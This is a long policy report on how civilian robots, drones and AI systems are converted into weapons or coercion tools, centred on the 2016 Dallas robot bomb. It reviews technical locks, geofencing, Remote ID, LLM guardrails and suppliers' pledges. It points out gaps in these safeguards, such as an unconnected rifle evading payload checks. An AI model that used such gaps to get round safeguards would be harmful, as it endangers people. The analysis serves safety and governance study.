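# Auditing, stopping and authorising civilian robots and AI systems that could be turned into weapons

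## How a civilian machine becomes a weapon or an enforcement tool

Companies sell robots and AI systems for civilian work such as inspecting pipelines, delivering parcels, examining suspicious packages or sorting through video. A general-purpose robot is a mobile machine that its maker sells for many such tasks and does not design as a weapon. Its owner can still turn it into a weapon, or into a tool for coercing people, by changing its hardware, software or task. Such a change, called a conversion, is also possible for an AI system with no body. Many parties have some power to permit or prevent a conversion. Makers set terms of sale, legislatures ban some weapons, city councils and police chiefs approve equipment, engineers fit stop buttons, and prosecutors or auditors examine what happened afterwards.

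### Dallas, July 2016

The first known case of American police using a robot to kill someone took place in Dallas, Texas. On the evening of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army veteran, opened fire on police at the end of a protest march. He killed five officers and wounded nine other officers and two civilians. According to Police1's *Timeline*, officers had him cornered in a hallway of El Centro College from about 9:15 p.m., and a negotiator talked with him there for about four hours. Johnson refused to surrender, kept shooting and falsely claimed that he had planted explosives around downtown. At about 1:28 a.m., police killed him with a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, which a remote-controlled robot had carried down the hallway.

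The robot was a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1, a bomb-disposal machine made by a subsidiary of the defence company Northrop Grumman. *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James, 2016), a briefing for Congress, says it has a camera and an arm that can lift 60 to 145 pounds, depending on how far it reaches. Police usually use this series of robots to watch crime scenes, help in hostage negotiations and defuse bombs. Accounts differ on how Dallas got the robot. DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016) quotes the police chief, David Brown, as saying that the department bought it in 2008 for $151,000. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* reports that it came in May 2016 through the Pentagon's 1033 programme, which gives surplus military equipment to police. The training materials MuckRock obtained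 were seven slides from 2003, and nothing in them suggested that anyone had considered arming the robot.

WFAA (2021), a local television station, reconstructed the decision from interviews and police video. The tactical team considered using a .50-calibre weapon, roping down the outside of the building and entering through the ceiling, but rejected all three as too dangerous. They also rejected waiting, because Johnson could have charged them in the narrow hallway. Senior Corporal Jeremy Borchardt and others then proposed the robot, and Brown approved it. "They improvised this whole idea in about 15, 20 minutes," Brown told reporters. He said his only guidance on the size of the charge was not to bring the building down.

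The officers steadied the explosive on the robot with a book from the college library. Johnson had heard that the robot was carrying a phone. Borchardt drove the robot towards Johnson, watching through its camera, and pressed the detonator twice, but nothing happened. As he pressed it a third time, a colleague pressed a backup detonator and the charge went off.

Experts disagreed over whether the method mattered. Some of those James quoted held that where the law permits lethal force, it permits almost any form of it, and that the robot was ethically no different from a sniper's rifle. Others feared that officers who face no risk will find force easier to use and have less reason to keep talking. Brown said that trying to get a sniper into position would have exposed more officers, the Dallas Observer reported, and the robot removed that risk. This may have made little difference to the decision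 when five officers were dead and rounds were still coming through the walls, but in a quieter siege it could decide whether police use force or keep talking.

The review took eighteen months. Officers in fatal shootings in Dallas usually face two inquiries, one by internal affairs into department policy and one by the district attorney into possible crimes. Aguilar, in *shooting investigation ends*, reported that the criminal inquiry drew on 170 hours of body-camera video and interviews with more than 240 people. On 31 January 2018 a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether a criminal case goes ahead, declined to bring charges. That settled whether the officers had committed a crime, but a grand jury does not decide whether police should arm robots or whose agreement they should need. Internal affairs could have checked the decision to arm the robot against department policy,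 but if the policy, like the training slides, did not mention armed robots, there was little to check it against.

Outsiders had trouble judging the case for themselves. The district attorney returned all the evidence to the Dallas police, and the authorities withheld ballistic reports and transcripts of the negotiations, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018). WFAA asked for the investigation file in October 2018 and won a ruling from the state attorney general, but the police released most of the video only in 2021, after the station complained that they were not complying.

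That same year, Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1758* set a rule for such cases. Police who use force by "drone", which the act defines to include ground robots, can claim legal justification only if their agency has already adopted a written policy and filed it with the state. Dallas police have kept the option of using a robot bomb, according to Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* (2023), but few other forces have followed. *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022) reported that San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 3 in 2022 to allow the tactic. The supervisors reversed their decision within days.

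### New hardware, new software, new task

The Dallas police changed the robot's hardware by giving it a new payload, the term for any equipment a robot carries, such as a camera, arm or weapon. A company can do this more deliberately. *Regulating Police Robots*, a legal survey by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, reports that Ghost Robotics has demonstrated one of its four-legged robots with a firearm. A gun mount takes engineering, but the Dallas police prepared their charge in minutes using a library book, so a lack of skill or preparation time is a weak barrier. Both modifications leave physical evidence, such as a bracket, wiring or blast damage.

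Software can convert a robot without any change to its body. Some patrol robots run facial recognition or read licence plates, and Isaacs and colleagues note that a road patrol robot in China detects traffic violations and identifies the drivers. Recognition software lets a robot whose camera would otherwise just record passers-by search for a particular person. In these examples the software is used to find people, not to aim at them, and the vendors offered it as a feature, but an owner who loads similar software onto a robot already in service changes it in the same way.

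Software can also take over from the person at the controls. Isaacs and colleagues describe a range that runs from full remote control, through robots that carry out a task while a human supervises and can override them, to robots that receive a general goal and patrol with nobody watching. One robot may work at several points on this range. The Texas act distinguishes autonomous drones from others and never treats deadly force by an autonomous drone as justified. Under that wording, whether two identical robots carrying identical charges were used lawfully could depend on the program each was running. The rule was still in force in the Texas Penal Code's *Limitation on Use of Force by Drone* (2025).

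The least visible way to convert a civilian robot is to change only its task. In 2024, in Hyannis, Massachusetts, a man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. State police sent in Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot weighing about 75 pounds, to corner him, then used tear gas and arrested him. "The suspect was stunned," the robot's operator told Kelly (2025), in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*. Spot carried no weapon, so the mission fell outside the 2022 pledge by Boston Dynamics and five other makers not to arm general-purpose robots.

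An inspector who examined that robot the next morning would have found the same legs, arm, camera and software as the day before. The man had fired at it during the standoff, according to Police Magazine, so the inspector might also have found bullet marks, but these would not show what the robot had been doing in the room. A log of its movements would be little better, because walking up to a person and penning him in can produce the same track. The evidence of a new task is mostly outside the machine, in the orders, the video and the operator's memory, so a check that relies on inspecting the product will miss it.

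Few people would object to the Hyannis mission, which was a hostage rescue, but other uses are harder to judge. Isaacs and colleagues report that police in Tunisia used robots to enforce curfews during the pandemic, and that Singapore's police have used them against smoking in prohibited places. The robots in both examples can put pressure on people without a weapon.

### How equipment and habits move

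A technology is dual-use when it serves both civil and military purposes. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) examined drone swarms that work with human operators. A swarm that can cover a disaster zone and help rescuers find and sort the injured can also gather military intelligence, and might one day coordinate strikes. Longo's study belongs to a Dutch project that develops such swarms for soldiers and emergency services together, so there is no separate civilian product to convert later. Longo argues that data, algorithms and categories move between the two settings along with the aircraft, and that designers therefore have to build in limits on what a system can be used for from the start.

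Ground robots have moved between military, rescue and police work. The PackBot, a portable robot that Kelly classes as military-grade, searched the debris of the World Trade Center in 2001, and some large police forces now use it to inspect packages and speak to suspects. According to a count cited by James, the Department of Defense gave police 479 bomb-disposal robots through the 1033 programme between 2006 and 2014.

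Most of Spot's buyers use it in industry, but its use is now spreading towards the border. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security reported on a trial in El Paso, Texas, in which first responders assessed Cerberus, a robot that the company RADēCO builds on Spot (Newsroom America, *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach*, 2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports migrants, has a contract to use Spot to search hazardous places such as border tunnels (Terpstra, *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'*, 2026). The stated purpose is inspection, but the people most likely to meet the robot in a tunnel are people ICE wants to detain.

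Working habits also carry over to new uses, and Longo describes how they become fixed. An interface puts certain alerts first, operators learn to act on them, and managers then write the pattern into job descriptions, training and standing procedures, until it seems like the only way to do the work. This account comes from a literature review rather than measurement, but it fits what happened in Dallas. American police were already sending robots ahead of officers to carry phones to barricaded suspects, and some had fitted them to deliver tear gas or flash grenades. Dallas police followed the same routine but loaded the robot with C-4. Johnson believed the robot had brought him a phone, which may have helped it get close.

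### Who can authorise, halt and examine

A conversion can involve many people and organisations. The maker designs and sells the machine. An integrator adds equipment or software, as RADēCO did with Spot. The owner acquires the machine, an operator directs it, and a commander gives the operator orders. A regulator enforces rules on products or agencies, an elected body votes on money and policy, and a court decides whether somebody broke the law. A supplier is any company that makes or sells the robot or provides the AI model or cloud service it runs on.

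Three powers matter most. Deployment authority is the legal or organisational power to decide that someone may acquire a machine or use it for a given purpose. Stop authority is the right and the technical means to stop a machine or withdraw it from use. The power to examine covers investigations after the event and audits, in which someone able to report failures checks a machine, its records or its use against a stated standard.

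| Power | Who held it in Dallas | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| To authorise | The police chief | Approved a plan that his officers had improvised in 15 to 20 minutes |
| To halt | The chief, by order; the officers at the controls, in practice | Let the plan run; either of two officers could set off the charge |
| To examine | Internal affairs, for policy; the district attorney and a grand jury, for crimes | The grand jury brought no charges; the evidence went back to the police |

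The police department was the robot's integrator, owner, operator and commander. The elected official closest to the decision was the mayor, Mike Rawlings. In Fort Worth Business Press' *'We were thinking, when is it going to stop?'*, Rawlings recalls that Brown told him about the robot and later said he had authorised deadly force, but Rawlings does not describe being asked.

The entry on halting is inferred from who held the controls, because nobody is named in the published accounts as responsible for calling the robot back. Brown was visiting wounded officers in hospital when he learned of the explosion, so if he had changed his mind, he would have had to phone or radio the hallway. The backup detonator, which guarded against the charge failing to explode, also made the plan harder to stop, because one officer's refusal to press the button would not have been enough to prevent the explosion.

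### How common these machines are

Roughly 2,000 Spots were in operation worldwide in November 2025, according to figures Boston Dynamics gave Kelly, and more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using them. The price started at about $100,000, but police tend to pay more. Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of its two, including add-ons. Seattle's police paid $360,000 for one in 2026 and plan to buy another, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). ICE intends to spend between $1 million and $2 million on Spots without inviting rival bids, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026). At these prices, that would buy roughly three to twenty robots.

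The Dallas Observer gave cost as one reason for the lack of imitators since 2016, as few departments can afford to blow up a robot. Cost limits robot purchases less, because grants often pay for them. A federal emergency-management grant covered Seattle's purchase, and state grants covered most of the cost in Massachusetts.

The figures give the number of machines and teams, but little information about what the teams do. Seattle's police have not disclosed how often they have deployed their Spot, but they said it cannot carry weapons, does not use AI to make independent decisions and does not use facial recognition. Those assurances cover the robot's hardware and software, but not which tasks officers may give it.

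Private buyers can choose from far cheaper machines. In November 2024 the authorities caught a Tennessee man as he prepared to fly a drone carrying a bomb into an energy substation, and in May 2026 a court sentenced an Arizona teenager to prison for planning to attack a Pride parade in Phoenix with an explosive on a drone. Winchester News' *Rep. Michael S. Day helps pass civil rights and technology bill*, a press release from a Massachusetts legislator promoting a ban on armed robots, describes both cases. Neither plot reached its target, and two examples cannot establish the release's claim that such attacks are increasingly regular. Control of the machine also differs from the Dallas case, because a person who buys a drone and straps a bomb to it acts without anyone's approval or orders. Once the drone is in the air, there may be no one else who can call it back.

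## Design features that make conversion harder

In 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots and to explore "technological features" that would make it harder for customers to arm them. Some products already on sale have features that could help, although engineers designed most of these for other purposes, such as keeping a robot balanced or drones away from airliners.

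| Feature | What it checks | What happens if the check fails | Conversion it can hinder | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed software | Whether the maker approved the code | The code does not run | New software | Commercial use |
| Payload authentication | Whether an administrator approved a connected device | The device gets no access to the robot's services | New hardware that needs those services | Commercial use |
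| Weight sensing | Whether the load is heavier than expected | Some drones can fly only low and close by; Spot just reports an estimate | New hardware, if heavy enough | Commercial use, for balance and flight safety |
| Recoil sensing | Whether something has jolted the load | The robot could halt | Repeated firing | No product; prototypes sense related forces |
| Geofencing | Position against a map | The drone stops, or the pilot gets a warning | Any kind, but only in mapped places | Commercial use, now often as warnings only |
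| Remote ID | Whether the drone's own transmitter works | A drone with built-in equipment should not take off | None directly; it helps police trace a pilot | Commercial use |
| Refusal by an AI model | Whether an order breaks a safety rule | The robot does not carry out the order | New task | Prototype |

### Locks on software and payloads

A maker signs each software release by using a secret key to compute a short code called a signature. The robot stores a matching public key that can check signatures but cannot create them. In a secure start-up, a small program fixed in the chip at the factory checks the signature of the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the software that moves the legs. If someone has changed even one character, the check fails and the altered program does not run.

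Phones and games consoles have used software locks for years. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) urges drone makers to use tamper-resistant chips, and notes that most drones sold in the EU will face mandatory cybersecurity requirements from December 2027. People have defeated software locks on many kinds of machine. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) collects the security flaws that researchers have disclosed in four-legged robots.

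A software lock, even if no one breaks it, protects only the maker's own code. Spot's owners can write programs that command the robot through an official interface, and they can attach a computer to run them. An owner who wants Spot to patrol a new street, or to run facial recognition on the attached computer, may not need to change the maker's signed software.

Payload authentication applies a similar check to equipment. A device that plugs into Spot can register itself by sending an identifier and a secret, which Boston Dynamics' *Payload Software Interface* compares to a username and password. An administrator then has to approve the device. Until they do, the operator sees a flashing amber "Unauthorized Payload" alert, according to *Configuration & Setup*, Emesent's instructions for a mapping scanner that fits on Spot. Once approved, the device can request a 12-hour token that gives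 it access to a few basic services.

Requiring an administrator's approval makes it harder for a stranger to connect a device unnoticed, but it does little to restrain the owner, who chooses the administrator. A police chief willing to approve a robot bomb, as in Dallas, could easily find someone to authorize the device. The identifier and secret can be any string of characters, and the device's developer writes its name and description, so approval doesn't confirm what the device is.

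### A rifle clamped to the robot

Suppose someone clamps a rifle to Spot's back and fires it by some separate means, with no cable or radio link to the robot. The start-up check passes because the software is unchanged, and the payload check never begins because no device has requested access. Boston Dynamics' *Payload Developer Guide* lists this arrangement, an inert payload with no connection to the robot's ports or network, as the simplest way to mount equipment. If an AI model plans the robot's movements, it receives only an order to walk down a corridor, and nothing in that order would prompt a refusal.

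The rifle does have weight, however. The forces under a robot's feet have to support its mass and account for any acceleration, so for a four-legged robot

F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + F₄ = m(a + g)

where the F terms are the forces at the feet, m is the total mass, a is the acceleration and g is 9.81 metres per second squared, directed upwards. A 34-kilogram Spot standing still presses on the floor with about 334 newtons, and a 3.5-kilogram rifle adds about 34 more. *An adaptive hierarchical control framework for quadrupedal robots in planetary exploration* (2025) uses this relationship to update an estimate of a robot's mass as noisy measurements arrive. The method also estimates how far forward or sideways the balance point has moved, but not its height.

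The estimates can be quite accurate. In an experiment in *PRIME* (2026), researchers attached two 2.3-kilogram barbell plates to the belly of a Go2, a small robot dog, and made it twist and hop. Their software estimated the added mass at about 4.8 kilograms, and the true figure was 4.6. A rifle would be easy to notice with an error of 0.2 kilograms, but one experiment with a fixed weight is weak evidence of how well the method would work on mud or stairs.

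Spot already has a version of this feature, a routine lasting about a minute in which the robot stands and estimates the mass of an unregistered payload (Boston Dynamics, 2022). DroneDeploy's *Payloads* shows that outside companies can build the routine into their own products. But it runs only on command, and it gives no estimate when the load is too light to affect movement much. It is meant to help the robot walk, and an owner can enter the load's mass by hand instead.

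Weight also cannot identify the load. One of Boston Dynamics' own example loads, an add-on computer with a second unit on top, weighs 3.11 kilograms, about as much as many rifles. Programming a robot not to walk with an unexplained three-kilogram load would prevent a lot of legitimate work.

DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, limits how high and far a drone can fly when it detects extra weight. In *Limited altitude question*, a post on the company's forum, Arnie R (2023) asked why a new Mini 3 drone would not climb much above 90 feet. A DJI representative replied that fitting propeller guards limited the drone to a height of 30 metres and a distance of 50 metres from its starting point, and that the owner could not change this. Another owner complained in *Dji, Future update request, Payload detect revamp* that leg extensions, bought to keep dirt out of the drone,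 also triggered height and distance limits.

These restrictions may be sensible in a system meant to keep flights safe, but in one meant to catch weapons they would be false alarms. They are also only anecdotes, and none of the experiments above measured how often a weight sensor would miss a weapon or mistake a harmless load for one. Because weapons are rare, even a low error rate would cause trouble. If each of the roughly 2,000 Spots in service changed its load once a day, and a sensor wrongly flagged one change in a hundred, it would stop about 20 robots with harmless loads every day.

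Firing the rifle would produce a more distinctive signal. A 4-gram bullet travelling at 900 metres per second has a momentum of 3.6 kilogram-metres per second, and the robot and rifle recoil with equal momentum. If they weigh 37.5 kilograms together, the shot pushes them back at about 0.1 metres per second, and the escaping gas adds to this. A kick or a bump against a door frame could push the robot just as hard, so the software would have to recognise the pattern of the jolt as well as its size.

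*Feeling Through the Load* (2026) describes a prototype that could help with this. It uses a legged robot's own sensors to estimate whether an outside force is acting on the load, how strong the force is and where it is coming from. It is also trained to distinguish such forces from a change in the load's mass. The project aims to help robots walk with loads that people or objects may push, and did not test gunfire. Testing that would mean mounting a gun on a robot. A proposed Massachusetts ban on weaponized robots would let researchers do so with a waiver from the attorney general (Wessling, 2025, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*).

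Even perfect recoil sensing would come too late to prevent the first shot. It could make the robot sit down before a second shot, but the rifle's trigger is separate from the robot and would still work. Halting the robot would help if it still had to move to find or aim at a victim, but much less if the rifle already pointed at a crowd.

### DJI's geofence

Geofencing limits where a machine can go, whatever it is carrying. DJI (2025) says it voluntarily introduced its geofencing system, GEO, in 2013 to stop customers from straying into restricted airspace around places such as airports, prisons and government buildings. In January 2015, after a drone crashed at the White House, DJI disabled flights over Washington, according to Fortune's *Drone maker disables flights over Washington D.C. after White House crash* (2015). A later Fortune article (2015) explained that the drone compared its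 GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot through an app and would not enter a restricted area. DJI was also working with a startup, AirMap, to add temporary restrictions, such as around stadiums during events.

Pilots with a good reason to enter a zone could ask DJI to unlock it. According to DroneXL (2025), DJI staff reviewed these requests by hand around the clock. This gave a private company a form of deployment authority. A fire service could have permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, and still have to wait for DJI before its drone would fly.

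DJI replaced its hard limits on where drones can fly with warnings in Britain and several EU countries from January 2024, and did the same for most of its consumer and enterprise drones in the United States from 13 January 2025. An American pilot who approaches a former no-fly zone now sees an alert and can keep flying.

DJI defended the change by pointing out that pilots had needed permission twice. The FAA's automated system could approve a flight near an airport instantly, but the pilot then had to apply to DJI as well, and delays were especially harmful for emergency services. DJI's map also followed international airport standards that did not always match the FAA's. The company argued that regulators hold operators responsible for where they fly, and that none had made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade. It described GEO as a tool for education and never for enforcement, and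 denied that politics had played any part. It also said there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe, though it gave no figures. The FAA told Hunterbrook, for its article *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, that it "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers."

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, disagreed with the company. He wrote that there was "substantial evidence over the years" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). Engadget also noted that a small DJI drone had damaged a firefighting plane over Los Angeles the week before, but that collision cannot have been caused by the American change, which came later.

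ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-sponsored study, predicted that the change would increase flights into protected airspace, but the researchers had finished collecting data before DJI acted. Their records include a flight over a federal prison in Terre Haute, Indiana, so the earlier limits had not kept every drone out of sensitive places. An older study from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University supports their concern more directly. It found geofencing largely ineffective at deterring unauthorised flights unless it strictly restricted what the drone could do, according to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*, and DJI has moved away from such strict restrictions.

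The hard limits were most useful against pilots who did not know or care where they were flying. They offered less protection against a planned attack, because the attacker could choose another drone or a target the map did not cover. A parade route, such as the one in the Phoenix plot, is on the map only if someone adds it for the day.

Governments are creating more no-fly zones. The FAA has proposed letting critical sites obtain restrictions on drone flights over their property, usually up to 400 feet. *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (sUAS News, 2026) calls this a "virtual no trespassing sign". The restrictions make a flight illegal but don't physically prevent it. In Europe, where DJI first dropped its hard limits, the European Commission plans to study whether future geofencing could stop drones from entering sensitive areas unintentionally.

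### Identifying the pilot

DJI and the FAA both put more weight on Remote ID, which works like a licence plate. A drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts an identifier, its position and speed, the time, any emergency and the position of its control station. Owners of older drones can add a module that broadcasts the take-off point instead of the control station's position. Most nearby phones can pick up the signal, but only the FAA can match it to a registered owner. The FAA can share the match with police and security agencies on request.

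The Remote ID signal is useful against conversion because it helps police find the pilot and may deter people who expect to be caught. It contains no information about what the drone is carrying. American rules require drones with built-in Remote ID to test it before take-off and stay on the ground if it fails, but somebody can still fly an older drone with no transmitter.

Many drones may still lack Remote ID equipment. ASSURE reports that by April 2025, only 50.03% of registrations for commercial and other non-recreational flying, and 30.51% of recreational registrations, listed it. Receivers work only within about ten miles, and no national network combines their data. Most flights last less than 35 minutes, which gives police little time to reach the pilot.

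Remote ID signals can be hard to interpret. On 24 July 2024, the FAA restricted flights over parts of Indianapolis during a VIP's visit, and ASSURE's receivers picked up two drones in the restricted area. The signals showed where the drones were but not whether they had permission to be there. The researchers suspected that one belonged to the police because it had a clear view of the protected site. The other had a poor view, which made a security role less likely.

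Engadget notes that owners can switch off Remote ID on drones weighing less than 250 grams. The European Commission wants to extend registration and identification requirements to all drones above 100 grams. According to Unmanned Airspace, it also planned to propose blocking takeoff until someone enters an operator number, although that number would not show what the drone was carrying.

### When an AI model controls the robot

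Some robots take orders in ordinary language. An AI model turns the order into a plan, and either the model or a separate safety layer can reject it. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) tests a prototype of such a layer with orders to block emergency exits, obstruct roads and find objects that could hurt someone. Because this kind of check applies to the order itself, it could catch a change of task that leaves the robot's hardware and software unchanged.

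Many of the test orders include a bad motive, such as causing chaos or stopping people from leaving, but real orders may include no motive or a good one. A model with a strict rule against trapping people would have refused to help in the Hyannis hostage rescue, while a model that obeyed anyone claiming to be a police officer would offer little protection. Similarly, someone who orders a search for a weapon might be planning an attack or looking for evidence after one.

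Refusal also works only if a model is involved. People steered the robots in Dallas and Hyannis by remote control, so there was no model to reject the plan.

### Open designs and the right to repair

All these locks depend on a supplier that controls the design. In much of robotics, researchers publish their software and hardware plans, so anyone who builds a machine from them can leave the locks out. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) examines how this openness affects the risk of misuse.

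Righetti and Boulanin take their examples mainly from war. Ukrainian companies use Betaflight, an open-source flight controller, in drones that explode on their targets. ROS, open-source robotics software intended for civilian work, now supports military robots too. Islamic State has combined commercial drones with open-source software to plan new kinds of attack and get round no-fly zones. Few groups apart from states can build nuclear or biological weapons, but Righetti and Boulanin argue that any motivated person or group could build a mobile weapon from open designs and ordinary parts. They expect AI models that can control many types of robot to reduce the engineering work further.

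But openness is only part of the explanation. Righetti and Boulanin say that commercial drones became so useful in Ukraine mainly because prices fell. Restricting publications would not change those prices.

One proposal is for researchers to assess a project before they release it. They could rate the likelihood and severity of misuse from 1 to 3 each and multiply the two numbers. A project that scores 2 for likelihood and 3 for severity gets 6, which calls for strong action to reduce the risk. Finished drone software would score higher for likelihood than a theoretical paper, because it takes less work to misuse. Researchers could then remove dangerous details, release the work in stages or limit access to people they trust.

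Their wider plan has four parts. Universities would teach students about misuse in their ordinary robotics courses, and funders, journals and conferences would require or reward risk assessments. Online repositories could ask people to prove their identity and state their purpose before downloading high-risk code, as gene-synthesis companies already do with customers. The robotics community would also agree on unacceptable uses and write them into licences, which could give developers grounds to refuse updates to violators or sue them.

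The download checks might slow the spread of future software like Betaflight, but they would come too late for the versions people have already copied. Licences are likely to influence universities and companies more than militias, and Righetti and Boulanin accept that voluntary limits may not be enough to hold violators legally accountable. Teaching and risk assessment are easier to start, though their effect depends on whether researchers are willing to hold work back.

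Righetti and Boulanin nevertheless call indiscriminate closure "a very damaging response." Open publication lets researchers reproduce each other's work, helps newcomers enter the field and speeds up development. They also worry that companies or governments could use safety rules as an excuse to close off research. Secrecy can also make security harder to judge. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* notes that the lack of disclosed flaws in two commercial robots may reflect either good engineering or outside testers' limited access.

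Owners may have reasons to object to locks. Supporters of a right to repair argue that people should be able to fix and modify what they buy, using parts and software of their choice. A robot that accepts only the maker's code can become hard to maintain if the maker goes out of business or leaves the market. American owners of DJI drones have reason to consider this risk, because the Federal Communications Commission has proposed banning some models it had already approved, including ones with thermal cameras (Popa, 2026, *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*).

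A maker could meet some of these objections by letting owners install their own software and having the robot keep a permanent record of each change. A fire service could then repair its robot without the maker's help, and an inspector could see that someone had replaced the original code. The record would not reveal a rifle clamped to the robot, though, because someone can attach one without changing the software.

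## Limits set by robot makers and AI suppliers

Suppliers can also try to prevent conversions through usage restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid certain uses, such as mounting a gun on a robot or letting an AI model choose targets. These terms are easy to write and, unlike a weight sensor or a signature check, can cover a change of task. They are harder to enforce because the customer already has the machine when a breach occurs.

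Suppose a robot maker forbids weapons and sells a robot to a security firm. Before the sale, the maker has to find out how the firm plans to use the robot (customer screening). The contract's ban has to be clear and broad enough to cover whatever the firm later does with it. If the firm then mounts a gun on the robot, the maker has to find out, even though the robot works on the firm's own site. The maker also needs proof, such as a photograph or a witness, before it accuses a paying customer. Finally, it needs a remedy, meaning a way to stop the use or penalise the firm, such as suing or refusing to supply spare parts.

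A failure at any one step can make the others useless. If a maker learned of half of all breaches, could prove half of those and acted on half of the ones it could prove, it would act on only one breach in eight. Screening avoids this problem, since a maker that turns a customer away has nothing to enforce, but customers' plans can change after the sale. According to the police chief, Dallas had owned its bomb-disposal robot for eight years when officers decided to put explosives on it.

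### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) reports that the letter was prompted by videos people had posted of powerful guns strapped to legged robots. Some of the videos explained how to do the conversion, and some of the robots shown came from companies that signed the letter.

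Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* contains the full text of the pledge. The companies promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to support anyone else in doing so. They were more cautious about checking buyers, promising to review each customer's "intended applications" for signs of weaponisation only "when possible".

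The words "when possible" leave each company to decide how much checking to do. A company that sells expensive robots directly to industrial customers can talk to every buyer, but one that sells cheap robots through online shops and resellers may never learn who the buyer is. A review of "intended applications" also covers only what customers plan to do. The companies did not promise to check on robots after the sale or to cut off customers who armed them, and they named nobody to check whether they kept the promises they did make.

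The letter warns that people could use robots to "invade civil rights or to threaten, harm, or intimidate others", but its promises cover only weaponisation, which it does not define. The pledge does not cover a robot that confines someone to a room, and it is unclear whether it covers one that releases tear gas.

The companies also said they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. This exception probably covers purpose-built military robots, and perhaps bomb-disposal machines like the one in Dallas, whose maker did not sign. A police force that already uses robots to deliver tear gas could argue that the exception covers that use too.

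Outsiders can learn little from a robot maker's signed commitment, as the case of Unitree, a Chinese company, shows. In May 2024, Chinese soldiers on an exercise in Cambodia displayed a robot dog that carried a rifle on its back and closely resembled a Unitree model. Unitree said that it did not sell to the Chinese military. That may well be true, but an army can buy through a reseller or a civilian front, so the robot could still have been made by Unitree. Unitree would have had to trace the machine to its first buyer to know whether anyone had broken a term of sale.

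The pledge's signatories wrote that their commitment alone could not fully address the risks, and they asked policymakers to prohibit misuse. Robert Playter, then Boston Dynamics' chief executive, told Axios that the public needed to be able to trust robots, and that this required "policy that prohibits bad actors from misusing" them.

### Boston Dynamics' terms of sale

Boston Dynamics went further than the pledge. Its contracts strictly prohibit any attempt to weaponise its robots, and buyers must accept the company's ethical principles, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass*. Under those principles, the company will not authorise or work with anyone who wants to use its robots as weapons or "autonomous targeting systems", or who does not comply with privacy and civil rights laws.

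The terms also require American police and other public safety customers to adopt a policy on how they will use Spot, and to publish it before they start. This is easier to enforce than the ban on weapons, because Boston Dynamics, a journalist or a resident can check whether a department has published a policy without seeing the robot. The terms do not control what the policy permits, however, so a department could publish one that lets officers use Spot to corner suspects.

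Boston Dynamics has promised "appropriate measures to mitigate that misuse" if a customer breaks its rules. NHPR, reporting on an immigration agency's plan to buy Spot robots, found it unclear what those measures would be. The company did not answer questions about what happens when a customer violates its terms or principles.

The silence matters because an ordinary lawsuit may not help much. A court that finds a breach of contract usually awards the supplier money for its own losses, and damage to a robot maker's reputation is hard to value. Someone injured by the armed robot would not normally be a party to the contract and might have no right to enforce it. Boston Dynamics could refuse to sell the customer another robot, and might be able to refuse repairs or updates, but the first robot would still be armed. Keeping its plans private could let the company respond to each case differently,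 but a penalty cannot deter customers who don't know about it.

Boston Dynamics can learn of misuse more easily than a maker of mass-market drones can. Only about 2,000 of its Spot robots are in service, so it can plausibly keep track of the buyers, and a photograph of an armed Spot would attract attention. But a police department or security company could still use one for coercion inside a closed building without anyone telling Boston Dynamics.

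### Ghost Robotics and Skydio

Ghost Robotics, an American maker of four-legged robots, has taken the opposite approach. Jiren Parikh, its chief executive at the time, said in 2021 that the company would not dictate to government customers how they used its robots. Instead, it restricted who could buy them, selling to the United States and allied governments. That year another company exhibited a Ghost Robotics robot with a rifle mounted on top.

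Ghost's policy relies almost entirely on screening buyers. Once an approved army owns the robot, no term restricts weapons, so Ghost has no breach to monitor or prove. The policy's advantage is that the company can keep to it, but it offers no protection if a friendly government later gives the robots to its police or uses them against its own people.

Skydio, which sells drones to American police and armed forces, seemed to have stricter rules until June 2026. That month, its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that the company had "gotten some things wrong" and had led people inside and outside it to believe that it would prevent the military from arming its drones. He said it was easy to sit in a Silicon Valley office, decide that a use "seems evil or bad" and write a policy against it, an approach he called "ultimately misguided."

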